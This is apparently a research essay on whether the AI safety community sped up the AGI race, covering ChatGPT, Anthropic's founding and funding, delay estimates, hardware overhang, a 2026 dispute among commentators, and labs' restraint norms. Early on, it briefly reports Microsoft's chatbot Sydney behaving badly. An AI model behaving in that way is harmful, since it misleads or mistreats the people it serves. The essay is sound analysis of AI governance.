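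A critic replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that human feedback was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He wrote that in the year and a half between the two, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up the method except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He later cited an estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. He also pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had apparently been trained without human feedback and behaved so badly that he thought it commercially unviable.

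Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it much easier to use, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. But his estimate of its effect was closer to the critic's than their disagreement suggested. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and estimated that it might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic guessed that the $10 billion sped up AGI three to five times as much as average AI investment would, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to between three and ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race itself by much more.

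Another commenter countered the defence by pointing out that if other people would have developed human feedback anyway, they would also have produced its safety benefits. Christiano answered that it matters when and how people do something, even if it would have happened eventually. He is right, but that applies to the harm as well as the benefits.

Ellen's estimate of a few years and Christiano's of a few weeks could both be right, because Ellen is estimating when a product like ChatGPT would have appeared and Christiano is estimating when powerful AI will. Such a product could have come two years later and delayed AGI by only a few weeks, if companies had then quickly put to use the computing power that had built up in the meantime.

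Christiano has an obvious interest in a low estimate, though he showed his reasoning and his main critic accepted part of it. More importantly, his estimate of a few days covers only his own work. It leaves out the scaling laws, which other companies could use as soon as they read them, and the decision to train GPT-3 at ten times the size of any earlier model. If Anthropic's founders did speed up the race substantially, they did it through the scaling laws and GPT-3.

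### The split

Hao traces the split to distrust of Altman. Amodei and his allies believed Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting them think they still had a say. They thought making decisions this way could one day be catastrophic if the decisions were about AGI, and several of them, including Amodei, took their concerns to individual board members.

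Amodei first suggested leaving to Jared Kaplan, a close friend from graduate school, and then to his sister Daniela, Clark and a few others. They agreed that if they were going to leave, they had to do it soon. "We're on a clock," one of them told Hao. Their scaling laws implied that each generation of frontier models would cost much more to train than the last, so it would get harder every year for a new company to catch up.

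That deadline applied only to people who meant to compete. A group that wanted to study safety at a smaller scale, or to campaign for a slower pace, could have left at any time. So Amodei's group seems to have decided to train frontier models when it decided to leave, not later under pressure from investors.

AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined Dario and Daniela Amodei in leaving to found Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders have described the split as a disagreement about safety. Hao agrees but adds that Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. In the racing model, only the wish for control counts as enmity.

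### Money from the safety community

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two rounds, much of it from people who worried about AI or gave to effective altruist causes. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round, invested in both, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum). Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, and Anthropic also named his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among its investors. Tallinn has said that Bankman-Fried's side bought about $500 million of nonvoting shares. If so, one effective altruist donor and his company supplied about 70% of the two rounds' total and had no formal say in how Anthropic used it.

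Tallinn responded to Ellen's criticism of the investors. He admitted that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. But he said that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money, and that without him and Dustin Moskovitz, Anthropic would have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thought the founders chose safety-minded investors because they didn't want profit to shape the company's early strategy. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer.

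He has a large financial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for the first funding round. In 2021 Amodei could tell investors that his team had built GPT-3, and $124 million was a feasible amount to raise. A company of about 40 people with no public product might have found it harder to raise another $580 million from investors who wanted a quick return. The community's money probably did more to let Anthropic do research before it had to sell anything than to determine whether the company would exist.

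The investments also served as an endorsement of the company. Tallinn acknowledged that the names of safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans. Tallinn said that the same worry had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky around that time. Still, it was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had refused.

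### Competing at the frontier

Anthropic said it built frontier models because some dangers appear only in large ones. When it announced its second funding round, it said that its research on sudden changes in language models' performance showed "the need for studying safety issues at scale". Amodei added that the scaling of AI systems is predictable, but that new abilities and safety problems can emerge unpredictably.

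If he is right, a lab that studies only small models will miss the most important problems. But the argument supports having access to large models, not necessarily building and selling the best ones. Some of the researchers could in principle have worked on other companies' models, but they would then have depended on companies such as OpenAI, which they had just left because they didn't trust its leader.

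At first Anthropic seemed to be holding back. When it announced its first funding round in 2021, Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the immediate term. It also kept its first chatbot, Claude, private for a time. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress. Moskovitz believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. When another member of the community asked several employees about this, some said it had never been a commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do.

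In April 2023, a month after that statement, the news site TechCrunch published details of a leaked Anthropic pitch to investors, which is how members of the community who had trusted the company to hold back learned of its plan. Anthropic wanted to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on a model with the working name "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Training would take tens of thousands of chips and about 10²⁵ calculations, probably more than twenty times as many calculations as Amodei's team had used for GPT-3.

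The products that followed were competitive but not revolutionary. In July 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers came to prefer. That October Anthropic was the first to offer an agent that could operate a computer, though the test version worked rather badly. Even Ellen doesn't think any of these was a major advance on the state of the art, and he considers Anthropic less reckless than OpenAI.

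By 2026, it was hard to describe Anthropic as staying a safe distance behind the frontier. Molly White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who assumes that OpenAI has lost its lead and thinks one reason was "bleeding huge amounts of talent to Anthropic". According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments are unlikely to do this over a model well behind its rivals.

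Anthropic's success means its founding can no longer be defended on the grounds that the company stayed too small to affect the speed of the race. But it strengthens the defence that Anthropic could influence other companies by example, since larger companies could have ignored the example of a small one.

### A new rival, or half of an old one?

In the racing model, safety depends on n, the number of teams, and e, the enmity between them. If Anthropic had replaced OpenAI after the split, n would have stayed the same, and the outcome would have depended on whether Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI and less hostile to its rivals.

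OpenAI lost many of the people behind GPT-3, which may have slowed it for a while, but it went on to release ChatGPT and raise billions of dollars more. Both OpenAI and Anthropic found enough money to hire more researchers after the split. Amazon alone later invested $8 billion in Anthropic. So the split added a rival, even though Anthropic's first employees came from OpenAI.

Suppose that the race in 2021 had four serious teams, Google, OpenAI, Facebook and one Chinese company, with enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill, at 1. If no team knew how capable it was, each would choose a safety level of 0.5. Adding Anthropic as a fifth team would lower safety to 0.4. Enmity across the whole field would then have to fall to 0.4 to bring safety back to 0.5. If bad feeling instead raised enmity to 0.6, safety would fall to 0.33.

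Splitting a strong team could be worse than this calculation suggests. In the model, teams cut corners on safety when they know they are weak, so each half had more reason to do so while it was weaker than the original team.

The evidence on Anthropic's hostility toward its competitors is mixed. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic was not trying to cast itself as the good guys and its competitors as the bad guys, and that it wanted to pull the industry in a direction where "everyone can be the good guy". But according to Hao, he regularly added "unlike Sam" or "unlike OpenAI" to his updates in company meetings. He may have meant both, since people can want a whole industry to improve and still dislike a particular competitor. Still, the split from OpenAI began with a loss of trust between people who knew each other well, and it is hard to see how it could have left the two groups less hostile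 to each other than if they had stayed in one company.

In Ellen's view, the safety community repeatedly backs founders who promise to be careful, comes to distrust them as they take money from large companies, and then backs new founders who promise to do better. OpenAI followed DeepMind in this way, and Anthropic followed OpenAI. The old lab stays open each time, so the race gains another company.

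## Would the race have happened without these people?

Large companies would probably have raced to build AGI without the safety community, but they might well have started a few years later. Blame depends on the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the community had acted otherwise. The best evidence is what other companies did when they, like OpenAI, had the chance to spend heavily on one huge language model before anyone knew what it would be good for.

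### The companies that hesitated

Google had the best chance to bet on very large models. Its researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, and it had far more money and computing power than OpenAI. Yet its leaders passed over Jeff Dean's proposal for a giant model after GPT-3 came out. They reorganised only after ChatGPT's release. Nearly six years after the Transformer, they merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, to build the Gemini models.

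Meta's leaders declined to fund large models too. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, thought scaling was a crude method that would soon reach its limits. According to Karen Hao, Mark Zuckerberg came to deeply regret sitting out. The Chinese researcher who told Hao that nobody in China would have financed such a project was describing investors' reluctance, not a lack of technical ability. Once ChatGPT had shown that there were customers, Chinese companies eagerly paid for enormous models.

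Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley no other company put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT. She credits OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. The safety community is connected to the race through that ideology. Most executives in 2019 didn't believe that AGI was possible and would decide the future, but someone who did had a reason to pay for a model with no obvious customer.

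Remmelt Ellen adds that Google had refrained from training on copyrighted text. This point is weak, because Google trained its 2019 model T5 on hundreds of gigabytes of web text, much of which must have been under copyright.

Valuable inventions have sometimes gone undeveloped for years. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. She also lists technologies that people held back out of caution, such as vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people commonly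 think.

Her examples show that it isn't safe to assume somebody else would have done it soon, but they are a poor guide to how long large language models would have taken. Few people were working on mould in 1930, whereas by 2019 several of the world's richest companies were already competing to build better language models.

### What was coming anyway

Deep learning did not depend on the safety community. Geoffrey Hinton's group trained its 2012 image-recognition network on two graphics cards made for video games. One of the two students in that group, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI three years later. Google started Google Brain in 2011. In June 2012, its researchers reported that a network running on 16,000 processor cores had learned to recognise cats from stills of YouTube videos. They already believed that bigger networks would work better.

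The main ideas behind GPT also came from outside the AI safety community. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that ordinary language researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, and says that Alec Radford's work on generative pre-training, the method behind GPT, had nothing to do with alignment.

Even the scaling laws had a forerunner. In December 2017, two years before the paper by Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI, researchers at Baidu reported that neural networks' errors fell predictably with more training data in translation, language modelling, and speech and image recognition. Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu but left in 2015.

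Google also built chatbots that it kept from the general public, partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged its reputation. It described one, Meena, in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and announced a stronger one, LaMDA, in 2021. Two of the engineers behind them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to start Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online two weeks before ChatGPT and took it down after three days of complaints about its errors.

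So if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, another company would probably have had a popular chatbot within a year or two. It is harder to say what would have happened without GPT-3. All of these chatbots except Meena came after it, and GPT-3 may have encouraged the people who built or funded them.

Cheaper computing would have made the bet easier every year. Suppose the price of a calculation halves every two and a half years, which is roughly how fast AI chips have improved. A training run that costs $10 million in 2020 then costs $2.5 million in 2025. At that price, a manager who is merely curious may be willing to fund a project that only a believer would have funded before.

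The technical ideas were common by 2020, but few people were willing to spend heavily on them. The people around OpenAI and Anthropic were willing early. If they sped up the race, they did so mainly by risking money and computing power on an idea that other companies could have tested.

### Putting a number on the delay

A simple calculation turns these judgements into years of delay. Suppose OpenAI had never made its bet, and each year there was a constant chance, p, that some other firm would make it. The expected delay is then 1/p years, or about 3.3 years if p is 30% and 1.7 years if p is 60%.

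The yearly chance covers all the possible firms together. Three firms with independent 11% chances have a combined chance of about 30%. The chance could also rise over time. If it starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year as computing gets cheaper, the expected delay is 3.7 years, compared with ten years at a constant 10%.

| Yearly chance that another firm makes the bet | Expected delay | Chance that nobody makes it within five years |
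|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 years | 17% |
| 50% | 2 years | 3% |
| 60% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 10%, rising by ten points a year | 3.7 years | 15% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p and reasonable people could choose very different values, but they are useful for comparing people's guesses. Ellen thinks OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by "at least a few years", which corresponds to a yearly chance of about a third or less. Scott Alexander thinks the world would have gained a couple of years if safety-minded people had kept out of the labs, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about a half. Although Ellen condemns what these people did and Alexander mostly defends it, their estimates of the time lost are fairly close.

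However, Ellen's guess is about a product, while Alexander's is about how long the world has before AI becomes dangerous. Such a product could have come years later without delaying dangerous AI by as much.

One group can also easily get too much of the blame. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* discusses how to divide responsibility among many causes of AI investment. If the causes are independent, their shares of the variance have to add up to 100%, but their effects can add up to more. Suppose annual investment in AI typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The safety community could therefore have had a large effect on the race even if Google's executives, Microsoft's investment and the invention of the Transformer did too.

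The argument that somebody else would have done it has another weakness. If ten labs are about to take the same step, each can truthfully say that its own decision makes little difference, yet together they cause the whole race. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the argument dangerous. Conjecture thinks that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it may appear to, and that a merely plausible case for doing so isn't good enough. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to work on, but it doesn't help estimate how many years the world lost.

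### What would the extra years have been worth?

Alexander thinks the lost years would not have helped. In his view, society needs more time between recognizing the danger and facing it, and slower progress would have delayed both equally. If ChatGPT alerted people in 2022 and dangerous AI arrives in 2030, they have eight years to prepare. If both had happened two years later, in 2024 and 2032, they would still have eight years.

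Some evidence supports this. The open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both appeared within about six months of ChatGPT, although their arguments were many years old. Most politicians and voters seem to have needed to see a machine that could talk before they took these arguments seriously.

But delaying one date would not necessarily have delayed the other. A world with slower progress might still have had unsettling demonstrations, frightening research or a persuasive book. The safety community already took the risks seriously, so it could have used every extra year for its work.

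Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, made a similar reply in April 2026, calling Alexander's account a straw man. He said that Bensinger, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, mainly want the political means to control how fast companies build superintelligence, and to stop for many years if necessary, rather than a short pause that would already have ended. Those means take a long time to create, so it matters when people begin.

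Habryka also counted more than 200 people worried about AI who went to work at Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from inside. He thinks they could instead have drafted treaties, prepared for negotiations between the United States and China, written material for members of Congress, and made the case to the public in books and films. Two extra years of work by 200 people would be 400 years of work, which is a lot for such a small field.

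It is uncertain how much of this would have succeeded. Good engineers are not always good diplomats, and members of Congress might have ignored a draft treaty about AGI in 2019. Still, a government that became alarmed in 2023 would have been better off with ten years of serious plans to choose from. Alexander's claim holds only if people can do little to prepare before the public pays attention.

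Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, doubts the value of delay for a different reason. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so a delay could just as easily push AGI's arrival into a worse period as a better one. He sees no good reason to expect AGI soon, and would rather people worried about AI spent their careers repairing governments and universities.

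Members of the safety community answered that they mostly wanted more time for technical research, which accumulates even while governments decline to act. But one of them was pessimistic about solving the technical problems even in a hundred years. For anyone who agrees, two or three more years of research are worth little, and only a lasting halt would help.

### The hardware overhang

Some people at OpenAI thought slower progress would be more dangerous. They worried about a hardware overhang, meaning unused computing power that builds up while AI research is slow and could make later progress abrupt. Christiano has said this argument was fairly common at OpenAI in its early days, and that the effect looks real in hindsight.

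His version of the argument has three parts:

1. If companies scale up slowly now, they will scale up faster later, because they will start from a lower level of spending. He would much rather that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.
2. If developers leave abilities unused, people will underestimate AI for longer and then have less time to adjust.
3. Most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so early years are worth less than late ones.

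The difference between $10 billion and $1 billion matters because it affects how quickly companies can scale up further. After a $1 billion run, several companies could quickly pay for one ten times larger. After a $10 billion run, a tenfold increase costs $100 billion, which hardly anyone can afford at short notice. Christiano guessed that this room to scale up quickly, known as overhang, mattered more than all the extra safety work the community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier.

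Computing prices halve every two and a half years, so cheaper chips alone would take more than eight years to bring the cost of a $10 billion training run down to $1 billion. A delay of two or three years would only about halve the cost. Better algorithms would lower it further, but fewer people would have been working on them if AI had progressed more slowly. A short delay would therefore have created only a modest hardware overhang. The greater danger would have been investors suddenly changing their minds and going from spending almost nothing on large models to spending billions.

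One of Ellen's three objections is that companies that use more chips also cause the industry to make more. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI as well as lending it existing ones, and the chipmaker Nvidia expanded production to meet the demand. If Ellen is right, OpenAI's early scaling used up spare hardware but also helped create the much larger supply that later models needed.

He also objects that a reckless company could use the same argument. In a 2023 essay, Altman wrote that reaching AGI soon and then progressing gradually might be safest, partly because there would be a smaller overhang of unused computing power. Christiano, Jack Clark and Holden Karnofsky had reviewed a draft. Once chips became scarce, Altman asked the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in new chip factories. That would be strange if his main worry were too much computing power. His request raises doubts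 about how much the argument guided OpenAI, though Christiano's reasoning could still be right.

Finally, Ellen objects that the argument assumes AGI will be built. If governments could ban its development, unused chips would do no harm. People who think a ban is possible will therefore see early scaling as purely harmful, while those who think AGI is inevitable will care more about how suddenly it arrives.

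Conjecture rejects the overhang argument too, along with the related advice to get as much as possible out of existing AI systems so that nobody is surprised later. On balance, the overhang probably reduced the harm of losing a few years, but it is hard to believe that it cancelled the harm entirely, given the effect of early demand on chip production.

### Who would have led instead?

The value of a delay also depends on who would have been leading when it ended. In a 2022 essay, Alexander asked why people who feared AI weren't more hostile to AI companies. He imagined an oil industry in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one friendly community and went to the same parties, and said this was how AI safety worked.

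He nevertheless advised against a campaign to shame the labs. He thought it would mostly hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they had safety teams and listened to the community's arguments. If they slowed down, he argued, companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048.

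Alexander acknowledged that the answer depends on the dates, which he had made up, and said the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060. In thirty years, alignment research could advance so much that even sceptics would pay attention. A careless leader with good alignment methods might then be safer than a careful one without them.

Alexander gave other reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. They paid for useful safety research and gave researchers access to their latest models. A campaign against them could also make AI researchers dislike the safety community the way Texas oilmen dislike environmentalists. These are reasons not to attack existing labs, but they don't show that founding them was wise. In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race against DeepMind.

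In 2026 he went further, writing that if MIRI had got its way, nobody would have founded Anthropic and no safety-minded people would have joined the labs. The race would then be among xAI, Meta and OpenAI, he wrote, and none of them would do any alignment work beyond teaching models not to say bad things.

But the same network helped produce OpenAI and, through Musk, xAI. Without the safety community, two of the three careless companies in Alexander's picture might not exist.

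Alexander could answer that he was describing a different case, in which OpenAI already existed and safety-minded people refused to work there. That case is reasonable to consider for 2021, when Amodei's group had to choose where to go, but it can't justify what the community did in 2010 or 2015. It also leaves out Google, which had the Transformer, its own chips and two unreleased chatbots.

Google is the most likely leader in a world without the safety community. It would have been cautious in some ways, since it kept Meena and LaMDA from the public while OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Google worried more about embarrassing answers and its search business than about human extinction. Without DeepMind, it would also have had fewer senior people who had thought about AGI at all. It might have released products slowly for years and then, if a competitor threatened it, sped up without much thought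 about catastrophe.

### The quarrel of April 2026

Alexander's picture of xAI, Meta and OpenAI was part of his answer to Bensinger. Bensinger had said he was usually sceptical about blaming people for worsening the race, because others might have done the same in their place. He thought this excuse was weaker for effective altruists, because their combination of views was so unusual.

He accused Amodei and a group of people close to Open Philanthropy of three bad habits:

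- They discussed only those dangers that they could already see in existing systems.
- They assumed that AI was controllable until someone proved otherwise, but also that governments couldn't cooperate until someone proved they could.
- They played down their fears in order to keep their influence.

He pointed out that in ordinary engineering, the builder has to show that a thing is safe. He thought typical scientists in the same positions would have stated their worries more plainly, and that the public would have reacted more sensibly than the experts did.

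Alexander replied that most of this was untrue. Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50%, and Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Alexander said MIRI should first admit its own part in getting DeepMind, Altman and Musk started. He accused MIRI and some supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, of trying to sabotage every strategy except their own.

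Alexander imagined Zuckerberg running the companies in the community's place, while Bensinger imagined a typical engineer or academic advising the public and the government. They could both be right, in which case the community improved the companies and made the public debate worse.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety research organisation Redwood Research, thought both posts were substantially wrong. He suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to Open Philanthropy's people about any of this. Shlegeris considered Bensinger's first two complaints reasonably fair to Anthropic's leaders, but not to the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, who had spent years thinking about dangers that didn't exist yet.

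Shlegeris also called Alexander's attack on MIRI's history "quite unfair". He said that MIRI spent almost all of its effort warning people about AI and arguing for a pause, and very little attacking colleagues. He thought Alexander was too generous to Amodei. Shlegeris believes Amodei puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, and he considers that position indefensible.

Both men then took some of it back. Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he meant to and for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy. He called his description of Amodei and the people around Open Philanthropy confusing and sloppy. His post had begun as an answer to someone who asked why he thought effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have had a good effect on AI risk. So even Bensinger, one of the movement's sharpest critics, thought it slightly more likely than not that its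 effect had been good.

Alexander withdrew and apologised for his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He narrowed his complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger, perhaps Yudkowsky and a few others. He also accepted that Amodei was less worried about an AI takeover than he had implied, but still thought that having someone like Amodei in charge of a frontier lab was better than he had expected.

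Neither gave up his main point. Alexander didn't retract what he had said about MIRI's part in DeepMind and OpenAI. Bensinger still thought his criticism of the culture was largely correct, but was unsure how to divide the responsibility among Open Philanthropy, the Oxford group and MIRI itself. That uncertainty makes it harder to blame one part of the community and excuse the rest.

Habryka was much angrier than Shlegeris. He thought Bensinger had described Anthropic's leaders fairly well, and he found it absurd to blame MIRI for DeepMind while defending the flow of people and money to Anthropic. Alexander's reply upset him so much that he considered leaving the field.

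### Sending people to the labs

The community recruited AI researchers as well as founding companies. Landau-Taylor says that it found, inspired and sometimes trained a substantial share of the labs' best researchers. He says the leaders of effective altruism openly supported this from 2015 to 2022, and invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at their conferences. The practice then became controversial, but it didn't stop entirely.

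Landau-Taylor also says people saw the danger in advance. In 2013 he asked two leading figures, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected their publicity campaign to help when it might inspire people to build AI faster. He recalls that both knew the objection and thought it might well be right, but neither had an argument that the benefits would outweigh that risk. This account relies on his memory of private conversations, but it fits with the racing model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the same year.

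People in the field still disagree about whether recruiting has done more harm than good. One participant in an online discussion argued that recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks has probably done great harm overall if the three labs count among the results. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including the community's long public record of concern and its ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, but he also found it quite plausible that the overall effect was strongly negative.

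His rule is a good one. Under it, critics who blame the community for everything OpenAI did must also count the safety researchers the community trained, and defenders who credit the community with the whole field of AI safety must also count its role in creating the labs.

Some people excuse today's recruiting from the safety community because so many others now want to build AGI. In 2008 hardly anyone took AGI seriously, so one persuasive writer could make a big difference. Now the labs have plenty of applicants, and one more safety researcher adds little to their speed but a good deal to a small field. A critic of this view replied that most of the newcomers follow fashion, while people who think for themselves about what advanced AI will be like can show everyone else what to build next. He thought that Anthropic had caught up with larger rivals partly because its staff took ideas such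 as self-improving AI seriously. If that's right, a few recruits from the safety community could speed up a lab more than the same number of other hires.

Habryka judges a recruiting programme by whether it sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to places where their main job is to help others understand what is happening. He estimates from his own spreadsheets that about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism, weighted by ability, now works at Anthropic. Another participant doubted the figure, especially if it was meant to include people in non-technical jobs, and any such estimate depends heavily on whom one includes and how one weighs ability. But if Habryka is even roughly right, about half of the people the community might have asked to judge Anthropic independently now work there.

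## Have shared norms made the labs hold back?

Shared norms have led the labs to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish rules about them, but have seldom made a lab give up anything valuable for long. Even if the race was coming anyway, the safety community deserves some credit if it made the labs more careful. Testing that claim requires cases where caution went against a lab's interests, because otherwise the lab might have acted the same way without the norms. Four cases between 2019 and 2026 come closest to meeting that standard.

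### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. It also hoped that researchers would be used to asking whether to publish by the time a truly dangerous model came along.

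The delay did little harm to OpenAI, which had no product to sell and got a great deal of press coverage from the decision. Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype.

Because OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked, other people could build their own. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded Conjecture, announced that he had made a copy and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He still didn't think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he had come to think a norm of holding back was worth supporting. Leahy had no obligation to OpenAI, so this is a good example of a shared norm leading someone to hold back.

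One group that disagreed was enough to undo the effect of OpenAI's restraint. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. OpenAI therefore kept models of this size from the public for about six months instead of nine.

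The last stage of the delay seems to have protected very little. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people had rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but says it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing each new level of AI so that society can adjust to it. OpenAI thus drew a reason to keep releasing models from its best-known act of restraint.

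OpenAI continued to keep its leading models' parameters private, but by then it was selling access to them, so secrecy helped its business. When it withheld even basic information about GPT-4 in 2023, it gave largely competitive reasons, according to *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, 2023).

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, when no public chatbot was as good. It launched Claude in March 2023 (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, 2026), more than three months after ChatGPT came out. In an essay published that month, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided to prioritize using [Claude] for safety research rather than public deployments". It began offering Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In other words, Anthropic had not wanted to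 be the first to show everyone what was possible.

There is little independent evidence of Anthropic's motives. It did publish research in 2022 on making assistants helpful and harmless, which fits its account. But it had also just raised its second round of funding, so it didn't urgently need customers, and it may have been too small to serve millions of people. Nothing like the OpenAI emails from Musk's lawsuit is available to show how Anthropic's founders weighed these reasons at the time.

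In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a lot with this decision, because it might have had many of ChatGPT's users. But OpenAI's own staff didn't expect ChatGPT to be such a success, so Anthropic can hardly have known how much it was giving up. Its restraint is better evidence of good intentions than of willingness to accept a loss it could foresee.

Keeping Claude from the public also didn't reassure OpenAI, Anthropic's most important rival. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because of rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

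Withholding a product is also different from slowing down research. Anthropic kept training models while Claude was private, and soon asked investors for money to build "Claude-Next". A rival that learned of this had no reason to think Anthropic was leaving the race.

### The promise to stop competing

The most ambitious promise of restraint is in OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

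In the racing model's terms, OpenAI promised zero enmity towards a careful rival. If every team had zero enmity towards its rivals, all of them would take full precautions, however many teams there were, so the clause is potentially worth more than any of the labs' other promises.

However, the commitment leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Nobody knows how to measure whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was ahead and safety-conscious enough. When several labs are close together, each can plausibly think it will succeed first. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, which makes it less likely that OpenAI would ever be clearly behind.

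There is no public record of OpenAI ever invoking the clause. It came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger. They were responding to a leadership crisis, though, and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The talks ended without a deal, and Altman returned within days.

So far, OpenAI has given up nothing because of the promise, but the promise has been useful to cite. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman listed it among the ways OpenAI had structured itself to get a good outcome.

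Probably no one could enforce the clause today. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after agreeing to conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, says the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter. The group quotes a Delaware official who called this one of the key concessions. But it adds that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

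The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is weaker on this point than the group's summary suggests. In it, OpenAI agrees that it "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles" the company will use to carry out its mission. California could probably object if OpenAI deleted the Charter, but getting a court to order OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic would be much harder.

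The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. If they treated a late-stage race as a safety question, they could therefore help a rival even at enormous cost to investors. This would let directors keep the promise but wouldn't compel them to.

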